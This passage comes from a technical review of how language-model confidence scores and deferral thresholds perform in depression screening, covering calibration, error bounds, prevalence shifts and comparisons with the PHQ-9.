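This overconfidence is a problem for a clinic that takes a confidence of 0.95 to mean that 95% of such predictions are correct. It matters less to a clinic that uses confidence only to decide which patients to defer first, because accuracy still rises with each higher confidence band.

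### Confidence on general questions

Some models' confidence picks out their mistakes much better than this, but at least one model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions that tested skills such as attention, learning and social reasoning, none of them drawn from clinical text. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gave four levels of confidence.

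| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the most confident 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 55.1% |

Among the 10% of answers in which DeepSeek-R1 was most confident, only 11.3% were right. The model kept 18% of its answers and withdrew the rest. Only a quarter of the answers it kept were right, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew. A clinic using such a model would mostly act on wrong labels, while the cases sent to a clinician would mostly be ones the model had labeled correctly.

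DeepSeek-R1's failure-detection AUROC was 0.031, so reversing its confidence would give an almost perfect 0.969. A developer who compared the confidence with a few dozen known answers would notice the problem and could correct it. Uninformative confidence is harder to correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, but the kept and withdrawn answers were equally accurate, and no threshold could improve its accuracy.

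To find such models before anyone relies on them, Cacioli adapted the validity scales of clinical personality tests, which identify people whose answers can't be taken at face value. The screen flags a model that, for example, keeps nearly all its answers or tends to withdraw correct ones. The 14 models that passed had an average failure-detection AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.357 for the three that failed. A strong relationship is unsurprising because the screen and the AUROC both measure whether confidence goes with correctness. But the difference persisted in all 1,000 trials that used half the questions for the screen and the other half for the AUROC.

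An average of 0.624 is modest, even for models that passed. Four levels of confidence leave many answers tied, which limits how well any model can do. Ties can also make a curve misleading, because when many answers share the top level, the accuracy of the first 10% can depend on which of the tied answers come first. Accuracy for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, rose from 60.3% to 81.1% on its most confident 10% of answers, but Cacioli treats the rise as an artefact, and the model's failure-detection AUROC of 0.483 was slightly worse than chance.

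How well a model's confidence picks out its mistakes can also vary with the kind of question. Sonnet 4.6 had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.965 on questions about executive function (planning and self-control) and 0.485 on questions about prospective regulation. Every model that passed the screen scored below 0.55 in at least one of the six areas. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's results on general questions that its confidence will pick out its mistakes about depression.

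### Asking the model to check itself

In a self-check, the model first chooses an answer, and a second prompt then asks whether that answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tried this with five small open models on two sets of general questions: ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The comparison signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, converted into a probability over the options.

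On the science questions, the self-check raised Qwen-7B's failure-detection AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 for the same set of answers. With errors allowed in at most 10% of retained answers, coverage rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On the misconceptions, Qwen-7B's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and other models got worse. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.614 to 0.494. The prompt's wording also affected the results. With the smaller Qwen model, one version gave 0.620 and another gave 0.548.

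A plausible reason for the difference is that a self-check can catch a slip in reasoning but not a mistaken assumption, since the model relies on the same assumption both times. Phalod suggests something similar but notes that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, a self-check would not help much with DepressLLM's confident errors, because a model that mistakes old grief for current depression will probably make the same mistake when it checks its label.

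Adding the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, instead of averaging them, gives another confidence signal without the self-check's second prompt. On the misconceptions, this sum reached a failure-detection AUROC of 0.742 for Qwen-7B, well above the self-check. On the science questions, the self-check had the higher AUROC (0.886 against 0.753), but the areas under the risk-coverage curve were almost equal (0.143 and 0.154), partly because summing also changes which answers the model chooses. For a one-token label such as 0 or 1, the sum and the average are identical, so a depression screen using such labels would have only one log-probability signal to compare with the self-check.

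### When most answers say 90%

A confidence score can rank cases well and still leave a clinic with few thresholds to choose from. This would happen if a model screened 1,000 patients but assigned every patient one of only four confidence percentages.

| Stated confidence | Patients | Coverage with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 580 | 78% |
| 80% | 150 | 93% |
| 70% | 70 | 100% |

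If the clinic has enough staff to assess 400 patients, it would like a coverage of 60%, but no threshold gives that. At 90% the clinic defers 220 patients and leaves 180 appointments unused, and at 95% it defers 800, twice as many as it can see. It could pick 400 of the 580 tied patients at random to retain, but that choice would not use the model's confidence.

Real models behave much like this. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Two sets were general, and the third, PubMedQA, was based on biomedical research. They excluded two model-dataset pairs with unreadable answers, leaving 25. The median number of distinct confidence levels was six, and the most common level typically covered 58% of cases. GPT-5-nano gave the same confidence every time, so a threshold could only keep all of its answers or none.

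For most models, the percentages still separated positive cases from negative ones well once Sun and colleagues converted them to probabilities of "yes". The conversion is needed because a model's stated confidence applies to the answer it chose, so a confident "no" means a low probability of "yes". Sun and colleagues argue that some earlier reports of unreliable confidence came from skipping this step.

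Asking for more decimal places to get more confidence levels made the ranking worse in all six cases tested, because the extra digits were noise. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of ranking for which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

Token probabilities give more levels but cluster near 1. For the two models that exposed them, 65% to 94% of answers had a probability above 0.99. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant, spreads these values out without changing their order. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the coverage achievable at 5% error from 0–5% to 63–75%. This gain appeared only because the researchers moved the threshold in steps of about 0.005, which were too coarse to separate the original values, so a clinic that stored exact probabilities would gain no coverage from scaling.

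Combining several queries gives the finest confidence scale. Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about every case and trained a logistic regression to combine the replies. The median number of confidence levels rose from six to 228, and the largest tie fell from 58% of cases to 3%. But the risk-coverage curve improved in only ten of the 25 pairs and got worse in 12. It tended to improve for weak models and worsen for strong ones. Asking ten reworded versions of the original question worked somewhat better than asking the narrower questions, but it ranked cases better than a single stated percentage in only nine pairs.

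SToPS avoids the problem with only one query, because it adds up many token probabilities and can take almost any value between 0 and 1. This gives it a practical advantage over stated confidence even where the two rank patients equally well, but SToPS requires access to the token probabilities.

### Confidence on clinical text

The largest reported gains on clinical text come from a method that changes how the model reaches its answer. Sharma, Patel and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, do not ask a model which diagnosis fits a patient. They ask it to write descriptions of imaginary patients with each diagnosis and compare these with the real one. The main version, M-SMC (multinomial sequential Monte Carlo), works as follows:

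1. Start with a large set of guesses, each naming one diagnosis.
2. For every guess, have the language model write a description of a patient with that diagnosis.
3. Convert the written and real descriptions into embeddings and measure the distance between them.
4. Favour the guesses whose descriptions are close to the real one, and repeat with a stricter limit on distance.
5. Take each diagnosis's weighted share of the final guesses as its probability.

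The patient's entropy-based confidence then comes from these probabilities. If the guesses remain divided among several diagnoses, the system can defer the patient.

The best-known result comes from one model, AlpaCare-7B, tested on short descriptions of symptoms from six conditions. The competing confidence measures were agreement among repeated samples and answer-token probability.

| Method | Error on all cases | Error at 80% coverage | Reduction |
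|---|---|---|---|
| M-SMC | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Agreement | 49% | 40% | 18% |
| Answer-token probability | 63% | 59% | 6% |

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that much of M-SMC's lead at 80% coverage existed before it deferred any patients. The last column, calculated from their figures, is a better measure of how well confidence picks out mistakes, and M-SMC leads there too. The agreement curve was also erratic, with an error rate that swung between 14% and 49% over the stricter half of the thresholds, so a clinic that deferred more patients could have had a higher error rate among the rest.

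On published case reports from seven diagnostic groups, averaged over six models, the failure-detection AUROC was 0.923 for M-SMC. It was 0.760 for answer-token probability, 0.695 for stated confidence, 0.694 for agreement across eight reworded prompts and 0.584 for agreement across repeated samples. Of the four alternatives to M-SMC, repeated sampling gave the most accurate answers but the least useful confidence. Its confidence may have been less useful partly because the researchers used a low randomness setting of 0.2 in their main tests, which makes a model likely to repeat its answer whether or not it is right.

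Sharma and colleagues also report that M-SMC has a roughly thirtyfold advantage over answer-token probability on excess AURC, 0.0037 against 0.110. This measure is intended to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. Accuracy still affects it, because a bad ranking raises the excess less when there are few errors. For a classifier with accuracy a and random confidence, the excess is about −a ln a, which is 0.039 at M-SMC's accuracy of 96% and 0.36 at answer-token probability's 46%. M-SMC's excess is about 9% of its random level, and answer-token probability's is about 31%. Relative to these random levels, M-SMC's advantage is closer to threefold.

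A much simpler method did as well as M-SMC. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each diagnosis, assigned each patient to the diagnosis with the nearest average, and adjusted the probabilities using a labelled fifth of the cases. With one of the six models, this classifier had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.922 for M-SMC, and was about as well calibrated. M-SMC needs no labelled cases, but it takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient. Sharma and colleagues recommend the simple classifier as a standard comparison.

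These two results may not carry over to depression. A mouth ulcer and a cyst produce different descriptions, as do jaundice and asthma, but people with and without depression may describe a wedding or a funeral in much the same words. Sharma and colleagues warn that their method can fail when diagnoses share most of their features and the model's imaginary patients lack the detail that distinguishes those diagnoses.

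### Real patient records

Hospital records often lack the information needed to answer a clinical question, whereas case reports and exam questions usually include it. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of 626 prescriptions for 92 older emergency patients could be stopped. GPT-4o first looked for published criteria relevant to each medicine and then decided whether the patient met them. It did the first step well, but only 47% of its recommendations to stop a medicine were right.

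Deferring uncertain cases helped only a little. When the model's stated confidence was used to decide which cases to defer, the F1-score for the recommendations ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 as coverage changed. When the researchers also took five samples at a high randomness setting (0.8) and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the F1-score ranged from 0.62 to 0.73.

Most confidence scores were near the top of the scale, although more than half of the recommendations to stop a medicine were wrong. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the lowest score under the weighted vote, 54.5%, which Socrates and colleagues take as a sign of it. With two possible answers, the winner of a weighted vote must have at least half the weight, so a score below 50% was impossible.

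Some of these errors arose because GPT-4o filled gaps in a record with assumptions. In one case it advised stopping an antidepressant that can affect heart rhythm, although the record contained no ECG and no history of heart rhythm problems. Repeated sampling may not reveal such an error if the model makes the same assumption each time. The psychiatrists had a similar complaint about DepressLLM's confidence when a transcript contained little about current mood.

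*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested answer-token probability on both kinds of material. The MedJev model reads a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. On four sets of medical exam and diagnosis questions, its accuracy generally rose as coverage fell, so the answers it was less confident in were more often wrong. Its probabilities were also well calibrated on three of the four sets.

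On hospital records, the ranking was good but the probabilities were far off. MedJev had an AUC of 0.926 for predicting which patients would die in hospital, yet its average predicted risk was 31.2% when 2.6% of patients died. Lee and colleagues corrected this with a standard two-number adjustment, Platt scaling:

New log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Recalibrating on fifty labelled patients was enough to remove most of the calibration error. The AUC did not change, because recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk.

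But it does not keep them in the same order of confidence, which matters for deferral. In the invented example below, a is 1, b is −3.5, and confidence is again twice the distance between P and 0.5.

| P before | Confidence before | P after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 0.99 |

Before the adjustment, the clinic would defer the second patient before the other two. Afterwards it would start with the first patient, who has the highest risk of the three. Temperature scaling never changes this order for a yes-or-no label, because it leaves b at zero and so a P of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A depression screen with poorly calibrated probabilities could therefore send the wrong patients to a clinician even if its AUC were excellent.

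### Training a model to rank its own answers

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence estimates. The usual approach rewards the model for each correct answer, which tends to make it overconfident. A later variant also penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so at 90% confidence a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. This encourages calibration, but it scores each answer separately and doesn't measure whether right answers rank above wrong ones.

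Luo and colleagues reward the ranking itself. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), has the model answer a batch of questions and state a confidence for each, then ranks the answers by confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong answer costs the same amount, and the amount grows with the rank. For a batch of five answers, the amounts are:

| Rank by confidence | Reward if right, penalty if wrong |
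|---|---|
| Least confident | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.78 |
| Fourth | 1.28 |
| Most confident | 2.28 |

These are the weights that the AURC gives to errors at each rank. The AURC alone would penalise mistakes, but a model would learn nothing from confident correct answers. Rewarding correct answers as well trains the model to rank them further above the wrong ones. Re-ranking every case at each step, as the AURC requires, would be slow, so Luo and colleagues rank only the answers in the current batch.

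They report a substantially better balance of risk and coverage than with training for accuracy or calibration, both on tasks like those used in training and on different ones. The method isn't specific to medicine and needs only an answer key, so a developer could try it on depression with PHQ-9 labels. Training would then most heavily penalize confident predictions that contradict the questionnaire. But the psychiatrists who reviewed such predictions usually agreed with the model's prediction, so this training could make a model less confident about some of the people it had classified correctly.

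## How should the threshold be chosen, and does it hold for new patients?

A confidence score ranks patients, but a clinic still has to choose the score below which it stops using the model's labels. It can set penalties for mistakes and deferrals, fix the share of patients the model should classify, or fix the highest error rate it will accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule has the same form in all three cases and differs only in its limit. For each patient, the system finds the label with the lowest expected penalty, uses it if that penalty is below the limit, and defers the patient if it is above.

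The proof assumes that each patient's true probability of depression is available to the system. It also concerns errors and the penalties assigned to them, so it doesn't cover rules designed to raise the AUC, such as AUCROSS.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Chow's rule, in its simplest form, treats every error as equally bad. Suppose an error costs 1 and a deferral costs c_D. The chance that the model's label is wrong is the smaller of P and 1 − P, so the system should defer a patient when this chance exceeds c_D. With the confidence formula used for DepressLLM, that means

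Confidence threshold = 1 − 2 × c_D

The formula also shows how bad an error must be, relative to a deferral, to justify a given threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if one error is as bad as four deferrals, and a threshold of 0.95 if it is as bad as 40. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a clinic that would not interview 40 people to avoid one wrong label should choose a threshold below 0.95.

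In screening, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. The clinic has three options for each patient:

- Clearing her (labelling her "not depressed") has an expected cost of P × c_FN.
- Flagging her (labelling her "depressed") has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c_FP.
- Deferring her costs c_D.

Clearing is cheaper than deferring when P is below c_D/c_FN, and flagging is cheaper than deferring when P is above 1 − c_D/c_FP. The system should therefore defer when

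c_D / c_FN < P < 1 − c_D / c_FP

If a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.50.

| P | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of deferring | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Clear |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Flag |

A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this band because it treats misses and false alarms alike. At a threshold of 0.5, the system clears the patient with a P of 0.20 and defers the one with a P of 0.60, when it should defer the first and flag the second. With a threshold of 0.90, the system would defer the first patient, but it would also defer everyone with a P between 0.50 and 0.95, all of whom it would be better to flag.

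The difference matters most when depression is uncommon. In the invented test at 10% prevalence, 400 of the 1,000 patients had a P of 0.10, and 40 of those 400 were depressed. Any confidence threshold up to 0.80 classifies all 400 as not depressed, and the 40 missed cases carry a total penalty of 400. Deferring all 400 patients would carry a total penalty of 200.

A clinic can also move the decision threshold to account for unequal penalties, without deferring anyone. Clearing and flagging a patient carry the same expected penalty when P is c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), which is 0.09 with these penalties. In the invented group, labelling everyone at a decision threshold of 0.5 gives a total penalty of 514. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 reduces the total to 474, and using the band reduces it to 314. If the penalty for a deferral were above 0.91, the band would disappear and the clinic would do best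 to label everyone.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives a medical example of why the more likely label can be a poor guide. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction that he won't is probably right, but a doctor who knew the risk might treat him differently. With the costs above, a P of 0.30 leads to a deferral even though "no" would be right 70% of the time.

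This approach is weak because someone has to supply the costs. Franc and colleagues note that this is hard when mistakes and deferrals are measured in different units, such as months of untreated depression and hours of staff time. Limiting the number of deferrals avoids only part of the problem. *MOBA* (2019) points out that a standard method for doing this still needs the costs of the two kinds of mistake, or at least their ratio.

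### Setting the threshold by coverage

A clinic may know how many patients its staff can see but not how to weigh a deferral against a misclassification. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the deferral rate in this case. A clinic with 1,000 patients and 400 appointments can defer at most 400 patients, so it needs a coverage of at least 60%. To set the threshold, it can run the model on a sample of recent patients, rank them from most to least confident prediction, and use the confidence of the patient 60% of the way down the list.

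Resetting the threshold takes no questionnaires or interviews, so a clinic could easily do it every month. If many patients are tied at the threshold, Franc and colleagues' rule classifies a random share of them, and they proved that no other rule based on the same scores would do better.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested how well a coverage target carries over to new cases. Six open models answered 920 yes-or-no health questions after reading web documents, some of them misleading. The study ranked answers by a score that combined the model's confidence with a separate estimate of the risk that it was confidently wrong. It set thresholds on 80% of the questions and applied them unchanged to the other 184. The table gives the range across the six models in the two hardest conditions.

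| Target coverage | Lowest actual coverage | Highest actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.9% | 79.9% |
| 50% | 41.8% | 54.9% |
| 25% | 16.8% | 29.9% |

With only 184 questions, a coverage of 25% can shift by about six points in either direction by chance, which may explain most of the variation. The variation would still disrupt a clinic, because if coverage came out at 17% instead of 25%, staff would have about 80 more people to see for every 1,000 screened. When Han and colleagues ranked answers by confidence alone, one small model's coverage never fell below 73.9%, even with a target of 25%, apparently because most of its answers shared the top score.

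Meeting a coverage target also doesn't ensure that the retained labels are right. When the models read only a misleading document, the answers retained on confidence alone were 40.1% accurate at the 75% coverage target and 39.2% accurate at the 25% target, so declining more questions didn't improve accuracy.

### Setting the threshold by error rate

A clinic might instead ask that no more than 5% of the labels it uses be wrong. It can't simply pick a threshold at which 5% of past labels were wrong, because the true rate may be higher than the rate in a small sample. Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, describe a procedure that allows for this. They wrote it for question answering, but it works in the same way for a screen:

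1. Set aside a calibration set of labelled patients who played no part in training.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the retained patients (m) and the wrong labels among them (w).
3. Find the highest true error rate, R, at which w or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.
4. Begin with a strict threshold and relax it step by step for as long as the bound stays within the target. Use the last threshold that passed.

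If the calibration patients and the new patients are independent draws from the same population, the true selective risk will be at or below the target with 95% confidence.

The bound is easiest to calculate when there are no errors. The chance of seeing none among m patients is (1 − R)^m. For R = 0.05, this first falls below 5% when m is 59, so a clinic needs 59 retained patients with no errors to support a 5% limit. Each error raises the number of patients required. The last column shows how many labelled patients the clinic would need in total if it retained 11.5% of them, as DepressLLM did at a threshold of 0.95.

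| Errors among retained patients | Retained patients needed | Labelled patients needed at 11.5% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 510 |
| 1 | 93 | about 810 |
| 2 | 124 | about 1,080 |
| 4 | 181 | about 1,570 |
| 6 | 234 | about 2,030 |

Moon and colleagues found six errors among 85 retained people, an observed error rate of 7.1%. The upper confidence bound on that rate is about 13.5%, so their data can't show that the true error rate is below 10%, let alone 5%. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, with 100 errors among 501 people, the upper bound is about 23%.

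Small calibration sets also lead clinics to reject good thresholds. A system with a true selective risk of 2.5%, half the limit, would make no errors on 59 patients only 22% of the time. With 181 patients and up to four errors allowed, it would pass slightly more than half the time.

The procedure has to start from a threshold that retains enough people, since fewer than 59 can never support a 5% limit. The developer should fix this starting point in advance and stop at the first threshold that fails. Continuing past a failure to a more lenient threshold that passes gives the developer extra chances at a lucky result, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

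Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on general-knowledge questions with five language models, repeating each test on 100 random data splits. For Qwen2.5-14B on common-sense questions, with a target error rate of 15%, the average error rate was 14.2% when half the questions were used for calibration and 13.1% when a tenth were. On trivia questions, the averages were 12.6% and 10.2%. With less calibration data the bound is looser, so the procedure sets a stricter threshold and the model answers fewer questions.

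An average below the target doesn't show how often individual trials exceeded it, but their comparison of Clopper–Pearson with Hoeffding's bound gives a minimum. Hoeffding's bound is simpler and always at least as high. For DepressLLM's 85 people it would be 20%, and it needs 600 patients without an error to support a 5% limit. Each trial's score was the share of correct answers retained, or zero if the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target. With one model and a target of 25%, the average score was 0.92 for Hoeffding's bound and 0.79 for Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson never retains fewer answers, so its lower average must come from trials that scored zero, which made up at least about 13 in 100. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to the true error rate. The rate in any one test set varies around the true rate, so a clinic with a valid threshold should still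 expect its error rate to exceed the limit in some months.

A model can also meet a limit on total errors while missing many depressed patients. In the invented general practice, the model misclassified 22 of 710 retained patients. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.4%, which satisfies a 5% limit, but it missed 20 of the 28 depressed patients it classified. A clinic that wants to miss no more than 5% of the depressed patients it classifies needs a separate calculation, with at least 59 depressed patients among those retained. If 10% of retained patients are depressed, that requires 590 retained patients.

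### Choosing a threshold on the test patients

The ten invented patients in the introduction show how easily a threshold can look good on the data used to choose it. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, two of the seven retained labels are wrong. At 0.65, five patients remain and every label is right. But the only reason to choose 0.65 is that it excludes Patient C, who has a wrong label with a confidence of 0.60. Even if the clinic had fixed 0.65 in advance, seeing no errors among five patients would still give an upper bound of 45% on the error rate.

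*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the same effect with questionnaire cutoffs. The researchers treated the 44,503 participants as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes. In every sample, they picked the PHQ-9 cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| People per sample | Range of "best" cutoffs | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
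|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 percentage points |

The best cutoff for the whole population was 8. When the researchers used 8 in every sample instead of searching for the best value, the average overstatement disappeared. The search hardly affected specificity because about 90% of the participants had no major depression, so even small samples contained plenty of people without it.

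A confidence threshold can have the same problem, and the relevant sample size is the number of patients retained. Moon and colleagues plotted their results at many thresholds for the same 740 people. A clinic that chose the threshold with the best result on that plot would probably get worse results with its next 740 patients. To avoid this, a developer needs three separate groups of patients, one each for training the model, choosing the threshold and measuring the result.

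### When fewer patients are depressed

Even a properly chosen threshold can fail in a clinic with a different prevalence. P depends partly on how common depression was in the training data. If depressed and non-depressed people talk in the same way in both places and only their proportions differ, the correction is simple. It uses the odds, P/(1 − P):

New odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

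Suppose prevalence falls from 38%, as in the Korean data at a questionnaire cutoff of 5, to 10%. The multiplier for the odds is (0.10/0.90) / (0.38/0.62), or 0.181. A patient with a P of 0.975 has odds of 39, which fall to 7.07, so her P should be about 0.88.

| P at 38% prevalence | Confidence | P at 10% prevalence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
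| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

A clinic that kept the old probabilities would think the first patient's label had a 2.5% chance of being wrong, when the chance is about 12%. It would also defer many people it could safely clear. To keep the meaning of a 0.95 threshold, it would have to flag patients only when the old P was at least 0.995, and could clear them when it was 0.12 or less. The cost band of 0.05 to 0.50 would become 0.225 to 0.85 on the old scale.

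The correction is equivalent to Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.71. It requires an estimate of the clinic's own prevalence, which can be hard to get. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* used a large American survey to estimate the prevalence of major depression at 16.1% with a PHQ-9 cutoff of 5 but 4.8% with a cutoff of 15. If a clinic knew only that its prevalence was in that range, the first patient's P could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.92.

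The formula also can't convert one definition of depression into another. With a questionnaire cutoff of 5, DepressLLM's P is the probability of at least mild symptoms, and adjusting for prevalence won't turn it into the probability of major depression. The formula doesn't correct DepressLLM's existing overconfidence either.

### When the patients or the model change

Besides prevalence, two clinics may differ in how patients speak or which questions they answer, and these differences can make the model's confidence unreliable. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, studied this problem with two sets of short factual questions. Their scoring rule is a version of the cost rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong answer scores −0.85 and an abstention scores 0, so answering scores better on average than abstaining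 only if the chance of being right exceeds 85%.

The researchers calibrated each method's confidence on 500 questions from TriviaQA. Using its own calibrated confidence, the model answered 20.2% of new TriviaQA questions and got 23.0% of those answers wrong. With a separately trained component judging its answers, it answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. When the researchers moved to a second question set, NQ-Open, without recalibrating, both methods scored worse than a system that never answers.

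Fisch and colleagues propose deferring cases whose predicted probability is unreliable, even if it is close to 0 or 1. They aim to make the probabilities accurate for the patients who are retained, so that 70% of those with a predicted probability of 0.7 have the condition. They train a second model to choose whom to retain, using distorted copies of the training data to imitate unfamiliar data. On photographs and lung scans, this reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with choosing by confidence. They don't promise that the method will work for kinds of change that the distorted copies fail to imitate, and nobody has shown that it works for transcripts.

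Retraining the model can also invalidate a threshold. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning*, tested a speech model on 47 people from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. At a decision threshold of 0.5, it found five of the 14 who were depressed. Chen and Wu then retrained it three times from different random starting points, and at the same threshold all three versions labelled everyone "not depressed". Accuracy was 70.2% all four times, so a clinic that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

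### Thresholds for students at a Chinese university

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of thresholds on new people in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*. They compared decision thresholds, so every student gets a label.

The study covered 6,395 undergraduates at Huangshan University. The models used age, sex and answers to questionnaires on anxiety and other symptoms to predict whether a student would score 53 or more on the Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS), a 20-question form. The researchers compared logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, with three language models that read the same information as text (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). They tried four prompts with each language model. The language-model results below are for the two best combinations of model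 and prompt, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each with a few examples in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues used first-year students for development, 2,186 second-years as the Test group and 2,258 third-years as the Holdout group. The share of students above the SDS cutoff rose from 16.3% in the development group to 24.4% in the Test group and 27.9% in the Holdout group. They compared a fixed decision threshold of 0.5 with thresholds chosen on 391 first-years to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The chosen thresholds were 0.38 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.50 for Gemini, 0.466 for logistic regression and 0.174 for XGBoost.

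The counts below are per 1,000 third-years. The last two columns, calculated from these counts, show the total penalty when each false alarm has a penalty of 1.

| Model and decision threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 0.5 | 183 | 97 | 129 | 226 | 1,099 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 0.5 | 202 | 78 | 147 | 225 | 927 |
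| Logistic regression, 0.5 | 219 | 60 | 202 | 262 | 802 |
| XGBoost, 0.5 | 74 | 205 | 17 | 222 | 2,067 |
| XGBoost, 0.174 | 245 | 34 | 303 | 337 | 643 |

At a threshold of 0.5, XGBoost has the lowest weighted error in the table if misses and false alarms count equally, and by far the highest if a miss counts ten times as much. Lowering its threshold to 0.174 doesn't change its AUC but gives it the lowest weighted error in the second case, though the university would have to follow up 549 students per 1,000 instead of 92.

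The thresholds chosen in development held up fairly well. The researchers picked thresholds that gave a specificity of at least 80% among the first-years. Among the second-years, specificity was slightly below 80% for all four models (76.8% to 79.5%). On the study's main measure, macro-F1 (the average of the F1-scores for the two labels), three of the four models did worse on the Test group with their development thresholds than with 0.5. That is weak evidence against the chosen thresholds, because the researchers had selected them to maximise a different measure, a sum that rose from 1.30 to 1.49 for XGBoost.

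XGBoost also provides a check on the prevalence formula. Prevalence rose from 16.3% among the first-years to 27.9% among the third-years, so the formula would add 0.69 to each student's log-odds. The third-years' scores needed an increase of only about 0.46. One likely reason is that the older students also reported somewhat more anxiety, which their scores already reflected. Correcting for the full change in prevalence would then count part of it twice. A clinic with its own labelled patients would do better to recalibrate on them than to use the formula.

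Yang and colleagues also tested whether deferring students whose P was close to 0.5 would remove unstable labels. When they ran GPT-5.4-mini ten times on every third-year student, 23.6% got different labels on different runs. Deferring everyone whose median P was within 0.20 of 0.5, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.4, removed 90% of these students but deferred a third of the whole group. With Gemini, only 1.5% of students got inconsistent labels. An unstable model makes any threshold less dependable because the same patient can be retained on one run and deferred on the next.

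### Comparison with the PHQ-9

A clinic choosing a threshold should compare the model's results with those of the PHQ-9 alone, since the questionnaire takes a few minutes and gives an answer for everyone who completes it. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis in which the PHQ-9, at the standard cutoff of 10, had a sensitivity of 85% (95% interval 79% to 89%) and a specificity of 85% (95% interval 82% to 87%). Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with major depression, the questionnaire would therefore miss between 11 and 21 and wrongly flag between 117 and 162.

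These figures depend on how researchers established who was depressed. According to *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, a cutoff of 10 worked best in studies that used semi-structured interviews, the reference standard. In studies that used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can conduct, the best cutoff was 8. The figures may also not apply to the general population, because the specificity from the meta-analysis did not fit the American survey data.

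DepressLLM's results can't be compared directly with these because Moon and colleagues measured its errors against the PHQ-9 rather than interviews. A clinic would need to interview a sample of its own patients to find out whether the model, at any threshold, detects depression better than the PHQ-9 does.

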